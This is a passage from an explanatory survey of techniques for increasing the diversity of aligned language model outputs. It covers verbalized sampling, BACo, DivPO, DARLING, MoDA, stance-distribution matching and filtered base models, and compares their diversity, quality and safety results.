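Here $x$ is the text so far and $v$ is a randomly drawn next token. $R$ is 1 if the model reaches the right answer by always taking its top token from then on, and 0 otherwise. In one example, a model must write the price of a pair of football boots. Its top token, 20, leads to the right total, while 30 leads to a wrong one. A small classifier learned to predict points like this from Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity, and the sampler took the top token there and drew at random elsewhere.

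On three sets of mathematics problems, this method gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than an ordinary sampling filter, mainly at high temperatures. The same idea could keep a drug dose fixed while the advice around it varies. But the team measured variety by counting word sequences in correct solutions, so the gain may be mostly in wording. The method also can't make a good answer common if the model gives it a one-in-a-million probability.

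### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks the model for several responses and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. If the model always gives its most likely response, it repeats the same joke whenever it is asked for one, but its most likely response to a request for five is a list of different jokes.

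The table shows average diversity across the tested models, measured as embedding distance on a scale up to 100. Every method produced 30 texts per topic.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers per call | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one answer at a time. But asking for a list without mentioning probabilities produced 59–89% of that gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached a coverage of 92.8% when asked for all the answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8B Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. However, in Zhang and colleagues'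 study, people who compared pairs of texts rated the poems and stories from verbalized sampling as more varied than those from plain lists, so asking for probabilities may help more with creative writing than with short factual answers.

Verbalized sampling also recovered much of the variety that alignment had removed from a 70B Llama model. After DPO, the model kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity when asked for one poem at a time, and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Some of the base model's diversity was probably noise, so the share of useful variety recovered could be higher or lower.

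Verbalized sampling lowered a judge model's scores for stories by about three points out of 100, and the drop in quality was generally smaller for larger models. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, 100 samples covered 10% of the right answers with one answer per call and 67% with verbalized sampling, but the share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%. A 4% error rate hardly matters when brainstorming, but it would matter in a list of drug interactions.

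Verbalized sampling is the only method in this section whose developers report a safety test. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* mentions a check on over 350 potentially risky prompts, from which Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. The check covers requests that a model should recognise as risky, so it is weaker evidence about the rare answers to ordinary questions that the method is designed to bring out. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below 1%, which made the results even more varied. In the earlier prescribing example, such a request would make leeches a more likely answer.

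Some applications need one answer per call, for example when each call simulates a different person. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the person's description between calls. On the opinion questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. On open-ended survey tasks with four smaller models, rewording the question raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats, multiplying the effective number of outputs by about 2.7. Changing only spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

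### Letting the base model choose some of the words

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts by comparing Llama 3 8B with its aligned version. Ten answers from the base model fell into 8.13 clusters on average, and ten from the aligned model into 2.58, so the base model was 3.15 times as diverse. The aligned model had an average reward score of 7.62 and the base model 1.28, which the paper describes as 5.95 times the quality. The diversity ratio is meaningful, but the quality ratio isn't, because only the differences between reward scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would change the quality ratio from 5.95 to 1.6 without changing any preference.

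Their method, BACo, runs both models together and chooses between them as the answer is written. The best version follows three rules:

1. If the aligned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold $\gamma$, the base model writes the next token.
3. In all other cases, the aligned model writes it.

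Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the answer so far is "For a summer trip, I'd suggest the". The base model's most likely next word might have a probability of 6%, which is below $\gamma$, so the base model picks the destination. If it picks "Grand", the next word is almost certainly "Canyon", so the aligned model supplies it. Raising $\gamma$ gives the base model more of the words. BACo uses the base model where that model's prediction is uncertain, whereas in the experiment by Yang, Li and Holtzman described earlier, an aligned model supplied those words and diversity fell.

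Wang and colleagues scored each method by varying its setting, plotting diversity against quality and measuring the area under the curve, averaged over many pairs of metrics. On NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, the area was 0.142 for the base model alone, 0.200 for the aligned model and 0.474 for BACo. Across all the tests, they reported that BACo improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest competing method that needs no training.

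The choice of rule seems to matter less than mixing the models. Switching between them at random scored 0.451. On measures of meaning, random switching did worse than the rules (0.409 against 0.452), so the rules do help, but most of the gain came from including a base model. Combining two aligned models by the same rules gave an area of only 0.014.

BACo shows little sign of reducing quality. Four annotators rated its NoveltyBench answers at 4.04 out of 5 and the aligned model's at 2.83, and they found BACo's set of answers more varied in 79% of comparisons. The reward model had given the two almost equal scores, so its scores did not capture something that people cared about. On mathematics problems, BACo's answers were more varied than the aligned model's at similar accuracy. However, high values of $\gamma$ made some answers stop too early. BACo also needs the base and aligned versions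 of the same model, and companies that sell closed models rarely offer both.

The main tests of BACo did not measure unacceptable outputs. BACo may make them more likely because the base model contributed most at the start of an answer, and whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words. Wang and colleagues warn that greater diversity could amplify harmful outputs, recommend a content filter and say that BACo isn't meant for safety-critical fields.

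### Rewarding variety during training

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer separately. A reward that compares several answers to the same prompt can favour variety as well as quality.

Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) adapts DPO to keep outputs diverse by changing how the preference pairs are selected. The developer samples several answers to a prompt and scores their quality. The most unusual of the good answers becomes the chosen one, and the most common of the poor answers becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs as usual, which pushes it away from common answers as well as poor ones.

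*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines both aims in one reward. Its method, DARLING, multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a classifier. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming and two use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others, so they keep their full scores.

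One experiment compared DARLING with DivPO and GRPO by training the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real user prompts. GRPO rewarded only quality.

| Training | Win rate on general instructions (%) | Creative writing (Elo rating) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9 | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 639 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 905 | 5.49 |

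GRPO improved quality but removed more than half of the distinct answers. DivPO kept most of them, but its win rate was about five points lower than GRPO's. DARLING scored best on every measure here. It mostly preserved the 8B model's diversity, which was already at the level of an aligned model. With a 70B model, it raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26.

Multiplying the scores can reward a bad answer for being different. Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which seven are the same good answer with a quality of 0.9 and one is a bad answer with a quality of 0.3. Each good answer differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is $0.9\times\tfrac{1}{7}\approx0.13$. The bad answer differs from all of them and gets 0.3. Training would then make the bad answer more likely. To prevent this, the reward model must give unacceptable outputs quality scores close to zero.

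*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses this problem with a quality gate. Its method, MoDA, puts "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on up to six in the system prompt, and trains the model to answer differently in each role. The numbers have no meaning at first. The reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i=\lambda_q\,r_{\text{qual}}(y_i)+\lambda_d\,g(y_i)\,\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-s_{ij}}{2}+\text{penalties}$$

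where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity to the answer from role $j$, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. The gate $g$ is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so a bad answer earns nothing for being unusual. Because the formula uses the nearest other answer, five copies and one outlier don't count as a varied set. The penalties apply to excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role.

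With Qwen3-8B's written-out reasoning turned off, MoDA raised the model's average embedding distance over four open-ended tests from 0.164 to 0.419, compared with 0.271 for DivPO and at most 0.312 for DARLING. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The paper concludes that MoDA beats the other methods on diversity and quality together, but it measured accuracy with the roles left out, so the accuracy figures describe the model's ordinary answers rather than the ones measured for diversity.

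Quality scores for the varied answers rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench but fell slightly on two tests of scientific ideas. With reasoning turned on, MoDA's answers became far more varied, with a diversity score of 0.695, but their NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

A diversity score can overstate how much useful choice MoDA adds. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA named six different books, which gives the user more choice, but four had "Night" or "Midnight" in the title, and a crime novel such as *The Night Fire* is a doubtful answer.

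An advantage of the roles is that a developer can switch them off. For example, a medical chatbot could use the ordinary mode to answer a question about a dose and the six roles to suggest ways to remember to take the tablets. In the ablation tests, training without the quality term gave the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were on. Numbered roles without training gave much less variety than MoDA.

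The main tests of DARLING and MoDA, which also cover DivPO, did not count harmful answers. The closest measure is MoDA's result on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, run without roles. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 22.2% to 57.9%, but GLM-4-9B's fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. MoDA's gate should offer some protection, but its threshold is based on the worst of five answers from the starting model. If that model already gave unacceptable answers to a prompt, and the reward model didn't score them much lower, the gate could let similar ones through.

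### Setting the share of each perspective

Rewards for variety don't distinguish between a minority view and a strange one. With stance-distribution matching, Dierking and colleagues let the developer state which perspectives should appear and how often. The training objective is the usual reward minus the usual KL penalty, minus a second penalty for straying from a target distribution $q$ over perspectives. If $p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)$ is how often ordinary RLHF would express perspective $s$ at its optimum, the new optimum is

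$$p^\star(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

A smaller $\eta$ makes the second penalty stronger. Suppose RLHF would express two views 95% and 5% of the time, and the target is 50% each. With $\alpha=0.5$, the shares become 81% and 19%, and with $\alpha=0.9$, they become 57% and 43%. Unlike ordinary RLHF, the method never reduces the share of a perspective in the target to zero just because $\beta$ is large, although a big enough reward gap can still make that perspective rare.

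The second penalty changes how often each perspective appears but leaves the proportions of answers within each perspective as RLHF set them. If one in a thousand answers from a minority perspective is unacceptable, that rate stays the same when the perspective becomes more common. The overall rate of unacceptable answers can rise, but never above the rate in the perspective where they are most common. This bound holds for the exact optimum, and only if each answer belongs to one perspective. None of the other methods here has a comparable bound.

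One judge model picks out prompts where the chosen value is relevant, and another places each answer on a scale between the value's two ends. In a preliminary test, the team rewarded one end of one cultural value and set a target for another. An 8B Llama model moved towards the rewarded end on the first value and closer to the target on the second in both settings. This suggests the loss of reward needn't be large. The questions were everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, so they are a poor test of harm.

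Another limitation of the practical version is that it pools answers across all the relevant prompts, because estimating the shares for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could meet a target of 50% by always giving the individualist answer to half of the questions and the collectivist answer to the rest. Users as a group would then see both views, but someone who regenerated an answer would keep getting the same one. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural. They may be right for a public chatbot, but the pooled target doesn't restore output diversity as measured in the earlier sections.

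### A base model with a filter

A simple alternative to these methods is to sample a base model several times and discard the unacceptable answers. A perfect filter would leave the good answers in their original proportions, which preference training does not guarantee. In the earlier example with four answers, removing only the unacceptable one left an effective number of 2.9, compared with 2.5 after alignment at $\beta=5$.

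Real base models also produce a lot of useless text, which the filter has to reject along with harmful text. If a quarter of the answers are usable, getting ten good ones takes about 40 samples, which may be acceptable to a writer who wants ideas. One analysis put the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy on HumanEval at 1.6%, so getting a single working program would take about 60 samples on average, compared with one or two for the aligned models.

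The filter's errors are a more serious problem. Suppose it catches 90% of unacceptable answers and wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable ones. The table shows what gets through.

| Model and prompts | Unacceptable before filtering | Unacceptable after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, ordinary prompts | 1% | 0.1% |
| Base model, ordinary prompts | 10% | 1.1% |
| Base model, toxic openings | 76% | 24% |

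The first two starting rates are invented, and the third is the average that Mendu and colleagues found for six base models. On ordinary prompts, the filtered base model is about as safe as an unfiltered aligned one. On toxic openings, nearly a quarter of the outputs the user sees are still unacceptable. If the filter rejects every output, the user gets no answer, whereas an aligned model can explain its refusal or suggest something safer.

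A filter that keeps only the answers a reward model scores highest would reintroduce the raters' preference for familiar text. To preserve diversity, the filter should reject only answers that are clearly unacceptable or irrelevant.

The comparisons in this section don't include a filtered base model. Wang and colleagues tested the base model alone and a pool with half of the answers from each model, without filtering either. Since they recommend a filter for BACo, a fair comparison would give the base model the same filter. A useful experiment would give every method the same prompts and the same number of samples, then count the distinct acceptable answers and the unacceptable ones that remain.
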